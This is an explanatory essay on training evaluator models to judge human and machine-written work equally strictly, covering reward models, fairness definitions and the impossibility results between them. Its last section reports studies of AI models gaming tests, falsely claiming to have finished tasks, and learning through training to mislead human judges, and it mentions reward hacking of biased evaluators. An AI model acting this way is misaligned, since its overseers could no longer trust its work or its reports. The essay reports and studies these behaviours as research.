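# Training evaluators to be equally stringent toward human and machine-written work

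## Evaluator models and the ways authorship reaches a verdict

An evaluator model is a language model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects written work. Some conferences have tried using evaluators to review papers, and AI developers use them to choose between a chatbot's possible answers and to train other models on their scores. An evaluator can often detect whether a person or a model wrote the work, either from a named author in the input or from the style of the prose. If authorship alone changes the verdict, the evaluator is applying different standards to people and machines.

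*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). That share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 2019 to 2026 and is corrected for the detection software's errors. It does not separate pages that a model wrote outright from pages that a model only revised.

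### Three forms of evaluator

The simplest evaluator is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model given a work and instructions for judging it. It isn't trained specifically for this job, so its standards come from its general training and the wording of the prompt. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) gave three models the same prompt, which assigned them the role of reviewer for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The prompt lists the steps of a normal review, from reading the paper closely to weighing its aims, strengths and weaknesses.

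An older and influential prompt comes from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, and is printed in full in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The judge sees a user's question and two answers, explains how they compare, and then picks a winner or declares a tie. The prompt tells the judge not to let the order or length of the answers influence its decision, and adds, "Do not favor certain names of the assistants." The designers of prompted judges therefore anticipated early on that a name could sway a verdict, but they addressed this with an instruction, which doesn't change the model's weights.

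A reward model outputs only a number. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call this a discriminative judge, and they call a model that writes out its verdict in words a generative judge. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to write stories, points out that a bare score gives no reason why one story beats another. If a reward model takes half a point off a story because the prose sounds like a machine's, nobody can tell that from the score. A written critique gives readers some reasons to check, although it may not mention everything that affected the verdict.

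The third form is a trained reviewer, a model trained on the reviewing task itself, which writes a critique and usually gives a score. *CycleResearcher* (2024) introduced CycleReviewer, which reads a complete research paper and lists its strengths and weaknesses. CycleReviewer then rates the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and finally gives an overall score and a recommendation.

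Some trained reviewers learn only by imitation. OpenReviewer, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned from 79,000 expert reviews. *Re2* (2025), which presents a peer-review dataset, describes OpenReviewer as considerably more critical than general-purpose models of its day, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison suggests that training can change an evaluator's stringency, meaning how good a work must be before the evaluator accepts it.

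Others learn by imitation first and then from a score. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, had an 8-billion-parameter model copy the reviewing sessions of a much larger one, and then rewarded it for several things at once: valid actions, complete reviews, technical depth, criticism that points to the paper's content, and closeness to the human reviewers' average score. *ReviewRL* (2025) likewise combines the consistency of ratings with the quality of the review. The closeness term in ProReviewer is

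$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{s} - \bar{s}|}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the model's score, $\bar{s}$ is the human average and $\kappa$ is the width of the scale, 9 for scores from 1 to 10. If the human reviewers average 6 and the model answers 3, it earns $1 - 3/9 \approx 0.67$. If it answers 6, it earns 1.

This rule treats the human panel's verdict as correct. If the panel marks a paper down because its prose sounds like a chatbot's, the model earns full reward for marking it down too. Training a model to imitate human reviews has the same weakness, and adding more reviews of the same kind will not fix it.

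The forms of evaluator model overlap in practice. CycleReviewer is a trained reviewer that also serves as a reward model, since its scores are used to train a second model that writes research papers.

### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs of texts. As Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a model answer for every request. Developers convert these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score that the reward model gives to text $y$ in answer to prompt $x$. Let $y_c$ be the text that the annotator chose and $y_r$ the text that the annotator rejected. The model's predicted probability for the annotator's choice is

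$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose two essays answer the same question and the annotator prefers the first. The reward model gives the first 2.0 and the second 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training changes the weights to raise the score of the chosen text relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes coming from pairs that the model gets wrong.

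The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a reward model adds 3 points to everything a machine wrote, and both essays in the example are machine-written, their scores become 5.0 and 4.0, and the loss is still 0.31. Training on such pairs, however many, does not push the model to remove the bonus.

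Mixed pairs do expose this bias. If a person wrote the better essay and a machine wrote the worse one, the scores are now 2.0 and 4.0, and the loss jumps to 2.13. But mixed pairs are risky if human work wins most of them, because the model can then lower its loss by scoring machine prose lower in general, without reading any essay more carefully.

Once developers have a reward model, they can use it to train a writer through reinforcement learning. The writer produces texts in response to prompts, and the reward model scores each one. An optimiser then adjusts the writer's weights so that texts with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

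### A stated label and a telltale style

Zhou and colleagues describe an evaluator's verdict in terms of $Q$, the qualities of a text that matter to the task; $Z$, its other features, such as tone, length or formatting; and $C$, the context in which the evaluator reads it. Ideally the verdict depends on quality alone, $f(Q)$, but in practice it is $f(Q, Z, C)$. They call it judgment bias when a change in $Z$ or $C$ systematically shifts the verdict while $Q$ stays fixed. They distinguish this from judgment error, where the evaluator lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see how good the text is. An evaluator that overlooks the same false step in a proof regardless of who wrote it is therefore a poor evaluator but may still be even-handed.

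A stated label belongs to $C$. It can be a byline, a university's name, a disclosure that the author used a chatbot, or a line in the prompt that attributes the text to a particular model. Developers can often delete it. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer that writes critiques without scores, and they automatically removed author names, affiliations and acknowledgements from every paper it read. They say that the reviewer therefore decides "based solely on technical merit", but that claim is too strong because the reviewer still sees the authors' prose.

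Style belongs to $Z$, and it can reveal the writer without a label. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked 379 words that became much more common in biomedical abstracts after chatbots arrived, among them "delves", "potential" and even "these". In December 2025, half of the abstracts contained "these", compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. Finding "these" in one abstract doesn't show that a chatbot helped write it, since a third of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, but hundreds of such weak signs together provide stronger evidence.

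*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) also used word frequencies, this time to identify individual abstracts that were probably machine-assisted. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word distributions of the originals and the rewrites, and used that comparison to identify such abstracts in later years. An evaluator that reads the whole text has at least as much information, though it may not use it.

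However, style is unreliable evidence of authorship. Visokay and colleagues caution that the patterns detectors look for vary by context and also appear in human writing. These patterns also correlate with facts about authors that have no bearing on merit. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models were used in 37% of 2025 papers from countries where most people speak English natively, and in 72% of those from elsewhere. Penalizing machine style would therefore mostly affect researchers who write in a second language.

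Style also does not show how much of the work a machine did, because a text that seems machine-written may have been written by a person and copy-edited by a model. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share of assisted papers at 87% in the first half of 2026, but this counts any paper in which a model played some part in the writing. Nearly all authors who declare such help say they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing.

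Style is also harder to remove than a name, because the line between $Q$ and $Z$ depends on the task. Fluent prose should earn no credit when an evaluator checks a proof, but it may be part of what a teacher is marking in a school essay, in which case an evaluator that ignored it would be ignoring part of the essay's quality.

### Where unequal strictness does damage

A biased evaluator does the most widespread damage when its scores are used as a reward for training a writing model. Yu and colleagues describe a reward model as a proxy for its designer's goal, and a model in training improves on the proxy whether or not it improves on the goal. If an evaluator gives extra credit to a certain model's style, reinforcement learning will teach that style, since it is often easier to learn than sound argument. Zhou and colleagues warn of this problem, which is usually called reward hacking. Developers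 commonly add a penalty that keeps the writing model close to its starting point, which limits the drift but doesn't change the evaluator's preference.

In the review of papers, the harm is to individual works. Su and colleagues point to a surge in submissions to computer-science conferences and to reviewer fatigue, which make automated review attractive to organisers. An evaluator that is too lenient toward polished machine prose lets unsound papers through, while one that is too harsh rejects sound papers, including those whose authors used a model only to correct their English. Essay marking raises the same problem, but mistakes are harder to correct because a pupil usually gets one mark from one marker, and a pupil who happens to write like a chatbot cannot easily prove that the work is their own.

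Machines produce research and code in quantities no human staff could read, so an evaluator may be the only check on a result before someone relies on it. A bug does the same harm whether a person or a machine wrote it. An evaluator that is more lenient with machine-written code will let bugs accumulate in the work people inspect least, while one that is stricter will make engineers spend time defending code that already works.

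### The question

Can developers train an evaluator to penalize a flaw equally whether a human or a machine wrote the work? The penalty is the drop in score from a sound work to a copy with one flaw added. Equal strictness requires at least that this penalty be the same for human and machine writers when their works are equally good and the flaws equally serious.

An evaluator can deduct the same number of points for a flaw in human and machine work and still be stricter toward one of them. Suppose it accepts anything that scores 6 or more. It gives the human's sound work 7 and a flawed copy 5, and it gives the machine's sound work 5.5 and a flawed copy 3.5. The flaw lowers the score by 2 points in both cases, but the evaluator accepts the human's sound work and rejects the machine's. Any test of equal strictness therefore also has to measure how often the evaluator accepts unsound work and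 rejects sound work from each source.

An evaluator could also pass a test of equal stringency by detecting no flaws, since a flaw it misses doesn't affect any writer's verdict. This could happen with current systems. When Fang and colleagues ran ProReviewer on papers with deliberately inserted logical errors, its final reviews identified 27% of the errors, and the strongest competing system identified 21%.

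## What it means to be equally strict

Suppose a journal receives 200 manuscripts written by people and 200 written by machines, and an evaluator decides which ones to accept. A manuscript is sound if its evidence supports its main claim. Of these, 120 human manuscripts and 60 machine manuscripts are sound. The evaluator accepts 90% of sound manuscripts and 10% of unsound ones, whether people or machines wrote them. It therefore accepts 116 human manuscripts (108 sound and 8 unsound) and 68 machine manuscripts (54 sound and 14 unsound).

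The developer of the writing model could call this evaluator biased, since it accepts 58% of the human works and 34% of the machine works. The evaluator's designer could reply that its error rates are the same for both sources. A reader of the journal may care only that 93% of the accepted human works are sound, against 79% of the accepted machine works.

People disagree about what source neutrality means for an evaluator, or what it takes for its verdicts not to depend on the source. Most of the four main definitions come from research on decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or bail. In the formulas below, $S$ is the source, either $h$ for human or $m$ for machine. $Y$ is 1 if the work is sound and 0 if it isn't. $V$ is 1 if the evaluator accepts the work and 0 if it rejects it.

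### Changing only the stated author

The simplest definition, label invariance, requires the same verdict on the same text whoever the input names as its author. If $V(x,a)$ is the verdict on text $x$ with stated author $a$, then

$$V(x,h) = V(x,m) \quad \text{for every text } x.$$

Testers check this with a label swap, which keeps the text fixed and changes only the stated author. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, define two measures that suit it. They audited language models that grade call-centre staff, changing details such as the worker's name while keeping the meaning of the conversation. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change, and the mean absolute score difference is the average size of the change in score $s$. For $N$ texts and two labels,

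$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[V(x_i,h) \neq V(x_i,m)\big], \qquad \text{score difference} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|s(x_i,h) - s(x_i,m)\big|.$$

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts and found average flip rates between 5.4% and 13.0%. The more accurate models were not consistently fairer.

If the journal submits all 400 manuscripts twice, once under a person's name and once under a model's, and 20 verdicts change, the flip rate is 5%. This rate can be low even when the difference in scores is large, and vice versa. With a cut-off of 6, a fall from 9 to 7 doesn't change the verdict, but a fall from 6.1 to 5.9 does.

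Neither measure shows which source the evaluator favours. If 10 of the 20 manuscripts lose their acceptance under the model's name and the other 10 gain one, the evaluator is erratic but not biased. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models as criminal judges and measured these two faults separately. It calls a model inconsistent when its sentencing changes with a detail that should not matter, and biased when those changes lean in one direction. The more inconsistent models tended to be less biased, so ranking evaluators by flip rate could make the most biased ones look best. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts flips in each direction and tests whether the split is even. If 15 of the journal's 20 flips went against the machine and 5 in its favour, an unbiased evaluator would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

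Evaluators sometimes change their verdicts even when the label stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave judges the same comparisons repeatedly and found that GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, had a flip rate of 46% on one coding question and 0% on several others. A 5% flip rate after a label swap is little evidence that the label affects verdicts if the evaluator also reverses 5% of its verdicts when rerun with the same labels.

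The main weakness of label invariance is that a developer can achieve it perfectly by deleting the byline. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call this approach "fairness through unawareness" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and reject it because other features of the input can reveal whatever the developer removed. An evaluator that never sees an author's name but marks down chatbot vocabulary has a flip rate of zero, yet it may still reject good machine-written work.

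*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) divides a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The byline affects the verdict directly, and authorship also affects it indirectly, through the text's style and soundness. A spurious effect would arise if machines happened to submit mostly on topics that the evaluator marks harshly, since authorship would not cause the low marks. A label swap measures only the direct effect. It can miss part of that if the tester looks only at verdicts, because an evaluator can praise a feature under one author's label and criticise it under another's, a pattern that *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes in judgments of literary style.

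### Accepting equal shares

Equal acceptance requires the evaluator to accept the same share of works from each source:

$$P(V=1 \mid S=h) = P(V=1 \mid S=m).$$

For an evaluator that gives scores, the corresponding requirement is that human and machine works have the same average score. The fairness literature calls this statistical parity or demographic parity. It is popular partly because it is easy to check. As Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, checking it doesn't require knowing which works were actually sound.

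The journal's evaluator fails this test by 24 percentage points. To pass without changing its decisions on human works, it would have to accept 116 machine works. Only 60 machine works are sound, so it would have to accept at least 56 of the 140 unsound ones (40%), compared with 10% of the unsound human works. If the journal instead cut human acceptances to 68, it would have to reject at least 52 of the 120 sound human manuscripts.

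Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to this definition, and both apply here. First, it allows careful selection from one group and careless selection from the other. The evaluator could pick its 116 machine works by lottery, accepting about 35 sound works and 81 unsound ones, and the acceptance rates would still match. Second, a perfect evaluator fails the definition. It would accept exactly the 120 sound human works and the 60 sound machine works, which is 60% of the human works and 30% of the machine works. This 30-point gap is wider than the gap for the evaluator that makes mistakes.

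A gap in acceptance may still be a reason to look for bias. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models choose between two summaries of the same job applicant, one of which the evaluating model had written. GPT-4o favored its own summaries over Llama 3.3's by 45 points. When the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, they no longer found a strong preference, which suggests that GPT-4o may have written better summaries. They treat the unadjusted margin as descriptive and caution against reading it as bias.

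### Making the same mistakes at the same rates

Equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues named equalised odds, requires two equalities at once. The false acceptance rate must be the same for both sources, and so must the false rejection rate:

$$P(V=1 \mid Y=0, S=h) = P(V=1 \mid Y=0, S=m),$$

$$P(V=0 \mid Y=1, S=h) = P(V=0 \mid Y=1, S=m).$$

The journal's evaluator passes, with 10% on every count. So would a perfect evaluator, whose error rates are all zero.

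This is the definition that matches "equally stringent", because the two error rates describe how the evaluator treats work of a given quality. The acceptance rate also depends on how many of the submitted manuscripts are sound. If 120 of next year's 200 machine manuscripts are sound, the same evaluator will accept 116 of the 200 without changing its standards. Under equal error rates, the verdict may be associated with the source, but only because the source is associated with soundness.

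An equally strict evaluator accepts sound work at the same rate from humans and machines, and unsound work at the same rate from both. Researchers often use a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only how often each source's good work succeeds. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define self-preference this way, as do Xu and colleagues. The weaker version misses little when an evaluator picks one of two texts, because choosing the worse text means rejecting the better one. But an evaluator that judges works one at a time could satisfy equal opportunity and still be far too lenient toward machines, for example by accepting 90% of sound work from both sources but 10% of unsound human work and 40% of unsound machine work.

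An evaluator can be equally accurate on human and machine work without being equally strict. Suppose it judges 200 works from each source, and its only mistakes are rejecting 20 sound human works and accepting 20 unsound machine works. It is right 90% of the time for each source, but every error favors machines over people. Hu and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary model that sentences men to 100 months and women to 200 where the courts gave both 150. Its errors are the same size for both sexes, but they all favor men.

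Some flaws are harder to see than others, so an evaluator can treat each kind of flaw identically regardless of source and still have different false acceptance rates for human and machine work. Suppose it accepts 5% of works with an obvious error and 25% of works with a hidden one. If 60 of the 80 unsound human works have obvious errors and 20 have hidden ones, it accepts $3 + 5 = 8$ of them, or 10%. If 60 of the 140 unsound machine works have obvious errors and 80 have hidden ones, it accepts $3 + 20 = 23$, or about 16%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that testers can assess criteria like these within narrower classes of cases. For manuscripts, that means comparing error rates among flaws of the same kind and severity. The same problem is why the penalty for a flaw is useful alongside the error rates.

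Equal error rates can also conflict with label invariance. Hardt and colleagues show how to repair an unequal evaluator without retraining it, by giving each group its own cut-off. If an evaluator scores every machine-written text 1.5 points too low because of its style, lowering the cut-off for machine work from 6 to 4.5 would equalise the error rates. But the journal would have to know whether a person or a machine wrote each manuscript, and swapping the label would change some verdicts. To satisfy both definitions, the evaluator has to be trained not to penalise the style itself.

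An evaluator that detects no flaws would also pass this test, so a comparison between sources must include the detection rate for each source as well as the difference between them.

### How far readers can trust an acceptance

The reader of the journal starts from the opposite end, with a work that the evaluator has already accepted. Equal reliability, or predictive parity, requires the same share of acceptances to be correct for each source:

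$$P(Y=1 \mid V=1, S=h) = P(Y=1 \mid V=1, S=m).$$

When scores are probabilities, a related requirement is calibration within each group. Of the human works that the evaluator rates 80% likely to be sound, 80% should be sound, and the same should hold for the machine works. Someone who plans to build on a result has good reason to want this calibration.

The journal's evaluator falls short, since 93% of the human works it accepts are sound, compared with 79% of the machine works. The gap comes from the mix of submissions. The evaluator accepts 10% of unsound works in both groups, but there are 140 unsound machine works and 80 unsound human works, so it accepts 14 and 8 of them respectively. The machine group also has fewer sound works to offset the unsound ones.

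To bring the machine figure up to 93% while still accepting 54 sound machine works, the evaluator could accept only 4 of the 140 unsound ones. Its false acceptance rate would then be about 3% for machines and 10% for people. The reader could trust an acceptance of either kind of work equally, but the evaluator would be stricter toward unsound work by machines.

### Why an evaluator cannot satisfy every definition

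This conflict follows mathematically from the two groups' different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property in question. Here, 60% of human works and 30% of machine works are sound.

The researchers who proved it were responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that one led to the other. In the data 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with unequal base rates a tool whose labels are equally reliable must have unequal error rates. Her equation, in the terms of the journal, is

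$$\text{FAR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-R}{R}\cdot(1-\text{FRR}),$$

where FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates, $p$ is the base rate and $R$ is the share of acceptances that are correct. If $R$ and FRR are the same for two sources and $p$ differs, FAR has to differ. For human works the equation gives $1.5 \times 0.074 \times 0.9 = 10\%$. With the same $R$ and FRR, the machine works' base rate of 30% gives $0.43 \times 0.074 \times 0.9 \approx 3\%$, the figure reached above by counting.

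In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that an evaluator that gives each work a probability of being sound can meet three conditions together only if the same proportion of works from each source is sound or the evaluator makes no mistakes. The conditions are calibration within each source, the same average score for sound works from both sources, and the same average score for unsound works from both.

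The proof is short enough to run on the journal. Let $y$ be the average score of a sound work and $x$ the average score of an unsound one. If the scores are calibrated, the total for each pile must equal its number of sound works:

$$80x + 120y = 120 \quad \text{(human)}, \qquad 140x + 60y = 60 \quad \text{(machine)}.$$

Rearranging gives $x = 1.5(1-y)$ from the human pile and $x \approx 0.43(1-y)$ from the machine pile. Both equations hold only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. An approximate version of the theorem also holds, so allowing small differences doesn't remove the conflict.

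Equal acceptance conflicts with equal error rates too. Bargh and colleagues derive the condition, and in the journal's case the gap in acceptance is

$$(p_h - p_m)\times\big[(1-\text{FRR}) - \text{FAR}\big] = (0.6 - 0.3)\times(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.24,$$

exactly the 24 points between 58% and 34%. The gap disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the evaluator accepts unsound work as readily as sound work, in which case its verdicts are worthless.

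The table shows how each definition would affect the machine works if the evaluator kept treating human works as it does now. The equal-acceptance row assumes the best case, in which the evaluator identifies every sound machine work.

| Definition | Sound works accepted | Unsound works accepted | Acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Acceptances that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
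| Human works, for comparison | 108 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 58% | 10% | 10% | 93% |
| Machine works, equal error rates | 54 of 60 | 14 of 140 | 34% | 10% | 10% | 79% |
| Machine works, equal acceptance | 60 of 60 | 56 of 140 | 58% | 40% | 0% | 52% |
| Machine works, equal reliability | 54 of 60 | 4 of 140 | 29% | 3% | 10% | 93% |

Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result holds however the scores are produced, whether by people or algorithms, so no training method can avoid it. Developers who want equal strictness have to accept that accepted machine works will be unsound more often than accepted human works, as long as machines submit a lower share of sound work. If the base rates became equal, an evaluator with equal error rates would also accept both kinds of work at the same rate, and its verdicts would be equally reliable for both.

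### Works with more than one kind of author

All of these definitions except label invariance require classifying each work as human or machine-written, but many works fit neither category. In a field such as astronomy, where most papers now have some help from a model, counting any assistance as machine authorship would leave few human works for comparison.

Whether an evaluator passes a test of equal strictness can depend on how the journal classifies human drafts that a model has polished. Suppose 40 of the journal's 120 sound human manuscripts are polished drafts, and the evaluator accepts 32 of them and 76 of the other 80. That is still 108 out of 120, so its false rejection rate for human work is still 10%, the same as for machine work. If the journal instead counts the polished drafts as machine work, the false rejection rate becomes 5% for human work (4 of 80) and 14% for machine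 work (14 of 100), even though the evaluator's verdicts haven't changed.

A better approach is to compare each draft with a version that a model has polished. If the model changed only the wording, the two are equally sound, and an evaluator that judges soundness should treat them alike. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test by asking models to improve the clarity and wording of people's résumé summaries while preserving the applicant's experience and qualifications. Most evaluators still preferred their own revisions. The preference was generally weaker than for summaries written from scratch, though for some models it still exceeded 90 points. It's hard to say how much of that is bias, since the revisions were supposed to make the summaries clearer, and a résumé should be clear. Bias would be much easier to tell with a proof, where the evaluator would be judging soundness, which rewording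 leaves unchanged.

An expert who edits a machine draft may repair its argument, so an evaluator that rejects the draft and accepts the edited version may be correct. Equal error rates can handle this case as long as the journal judges the soundness of the final text. Label invariance still applies, so adding the words "edited by an expert" to an unedited draft should not change the verdict.

Neither case can be classed as simply human or machine work. It would be more accurate to record who supplied the argument, who wrote the sentences and who checked the result, and then to compare works that differ in only one of these. This makes the groups smaller, and in a group with ten unsound works, accepting one more of them raises the false acceptance rate by ten percentage points.

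### Works whose quality has no agreed measure

For a proof, a program or a loan, $Y$ can be a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the borrower repaid. A poem or an opinion essay may have no such fact, and without $Y$, equal error rates and equal reliability are undefined. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on demographic targets for generated content, runs into the same problem because predictive parity needs a true outcome and a fictional character has none.

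Researchers usually use a substitute. Wataoka and colleagues use people's preferences between two chatbot answers, while *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three other language models, which it calls gold judges. Xu and colleagues try two substitutes. One is a statistical adjustment for features such as length, tone and the use of pronouns. These features are partly style, so the adjustment could remove some of the bias it is meant to isolate. The other is a panel of 18 people who did not know who had written each summary. This is a cleaner test but a small one. The 95% interval for Llama 3.3's preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's ran from −22 to 47 points, too wide to show whether there was any bias.

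A larger panel would narrow the interval, but it would not help if the panel shared the evaluator's prejudice. Wataoka and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is not an ideal definition of fairness if the reference judgments are biased. Suppose the journal's panel dislikes chatbot prose and wrongly marks 20 of the 60 sound machine works as unsound. An evaluator that has learned the panel's taste accepts 90% of the 40 works the panel approved and 10% of the 20 it did not, for a total of 38. Measured against the panel's judgments, its false rejection rate for machine works is 10%, the same as for human works. But it has rejected 22 of the 60 sound machine works, so its actual rate is 37%.

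Nobody could do that last calculation for poems, because there is no true count to compare with the panel's. A tester can still swap the names on the poems and check whether the verdicts change, since testing label invariance doesn't require an answer key. The tester can also report how often the evaluator agrees with readers who didn't know who wrote the poems, as long as the tester calls this agreement rather than accuracy.

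## Whether machine authorship should ever count against a work

The definitions of equal strictness all assume that authorship by itself shouldn't count against a work. Some researchers dispute this, because evaluators miss many flaws and a work's source may indicate how many they missed.

### The argument for ignoring the author

The argument has two premises. One is that quality is a property of the work, so a proof is valid or invalid no matter who wrote it. The other is that the author is not part of the work, since putting a different name on a proof changes none of its steps. If both are true, there is no reason to consider the author when judging quality.

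Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, takes a similar view of research papers. He argues that polished prose now takes no effort to produce, so readers can no longer use it to tell good research from bad. He proposes that human reviewers judge whether a project is worth pursuing, while models re-run its code and recompute its statistics. He says a language model drafted portions of his own text, and that under his proposal readers should not care. He calls the paper a provocation, and it offers no data.

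When a work reports an experiment, the premise about quality holds if "the work" includes everything the authors did, but an evaluator usually sees only what they wrote. Two papers can match word for word, yet one can be unsound because its authors ran the experiment twenty times and reported only the best run.

This exposes a third premise, that the evaluator can see the quality it is judging. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should trust the geologist far more. If both then give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist keeps a minor advantage at best. In symbols,

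$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{argument}, \text{author}) = P(\text{true} \mid \text{argument}).$$

The equation applies only to a listener who can follow the whole argument. Yudkowsky also concedes that we always rely on authority to some degree, partly because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out.

### What the source can reveal about hidden flaws

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript.

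Suppose that 20% of human papers and 40% of machine papers contain a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 30% of the flawed papers from each source and pass every sound one. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a paper is flawed although it passed review is

$$\text{human:}\quad \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8} \approx 15\%$$

$$\text{machine:}\quad \frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6} \approx 32\%$$

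The reviewers found nothing wrong with either paper, yet the machine paper is about twice as likely to be flawed. If they caught 95% of flawed papers, the chance of a flaw would fall to about 1% for the human paper and 3% for the machine paper. If they caught all of them, knowing the source would add no information. A gap can also appear when the same share of papers from each source is flawed. If that share were 20%, but reviewers caught only 10% of the flawed machine papers, a machine paper that passed review would have an 18% chance of being flawed.

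So the source can be evidence, but that doesn't mean an evaluator should deduct marks for it. Of every 100 machine papers in the example, 88 pass review and 28 of those are flawed. A deduction rejects whichever papers were closest to the cut-off, including sound ones, so it raises the false rejection rate for machine work without helping anyone find the 28.

The same Bayesian reasoning would count against human authors if machine papers had fewer hidden flaws. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes AI agents running studies with human participants, notes that one reason for treating human and machine research differently is the presumption that human work gets more oversight, through co-authors' comments and internal review. But human oversight varies widely, and in some research groups it may be worse than an automated system's built-in checks.

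### Are machine errors harder to catch?

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI agents did most alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People would use the agents' findings to estimate whether the next model was safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it, because many of the judgments involved have no clear standard of correctness and human reviewers make systematic errors in them.

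The paper is mostly argument, but it cites some measurements of bad work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Neither figure comes with a human comparison, and Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this to change because of optimisation pressure. When developers train a model on human approval, reviewers mark down the errors they notice and the model learns to avoid them, so the errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss. They infer this from how training works, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured something close to it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People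 then judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which. Training barely improved correctness, but in one question-answering setup, judges accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41% before, on questions the model got wrong both times. The programs written after training also contained fewer of the common errors that people usually check for, as the argument predicts.

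This experiment compared a model with an earlier version of itself and did not test human writers, who also revise their work to please reviewers. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, so judges with more time might have done better.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect "alien mistakes", errors unlike the ones people make, which reviewers may therefore not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This step has the weakest support. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models made different types of errors in much the same proportions as people, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar inconsistencies in how people and models reason about everyday situations. But both studied reasoning problems,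 and a long research project leaves more room for strange mistakes.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked an automated research system called Agent Laboratory to run experiments and named two measures of success. When they listed the measures in one order, the system used only the first in all 20 runs, but when they reversed the order, it used both in 17 of 20. A reader of the finished paper would have little reason to suspect that the choice of measures depended on the order in which they were listed. Luo and colleagues did not test whether human researchers do the same.

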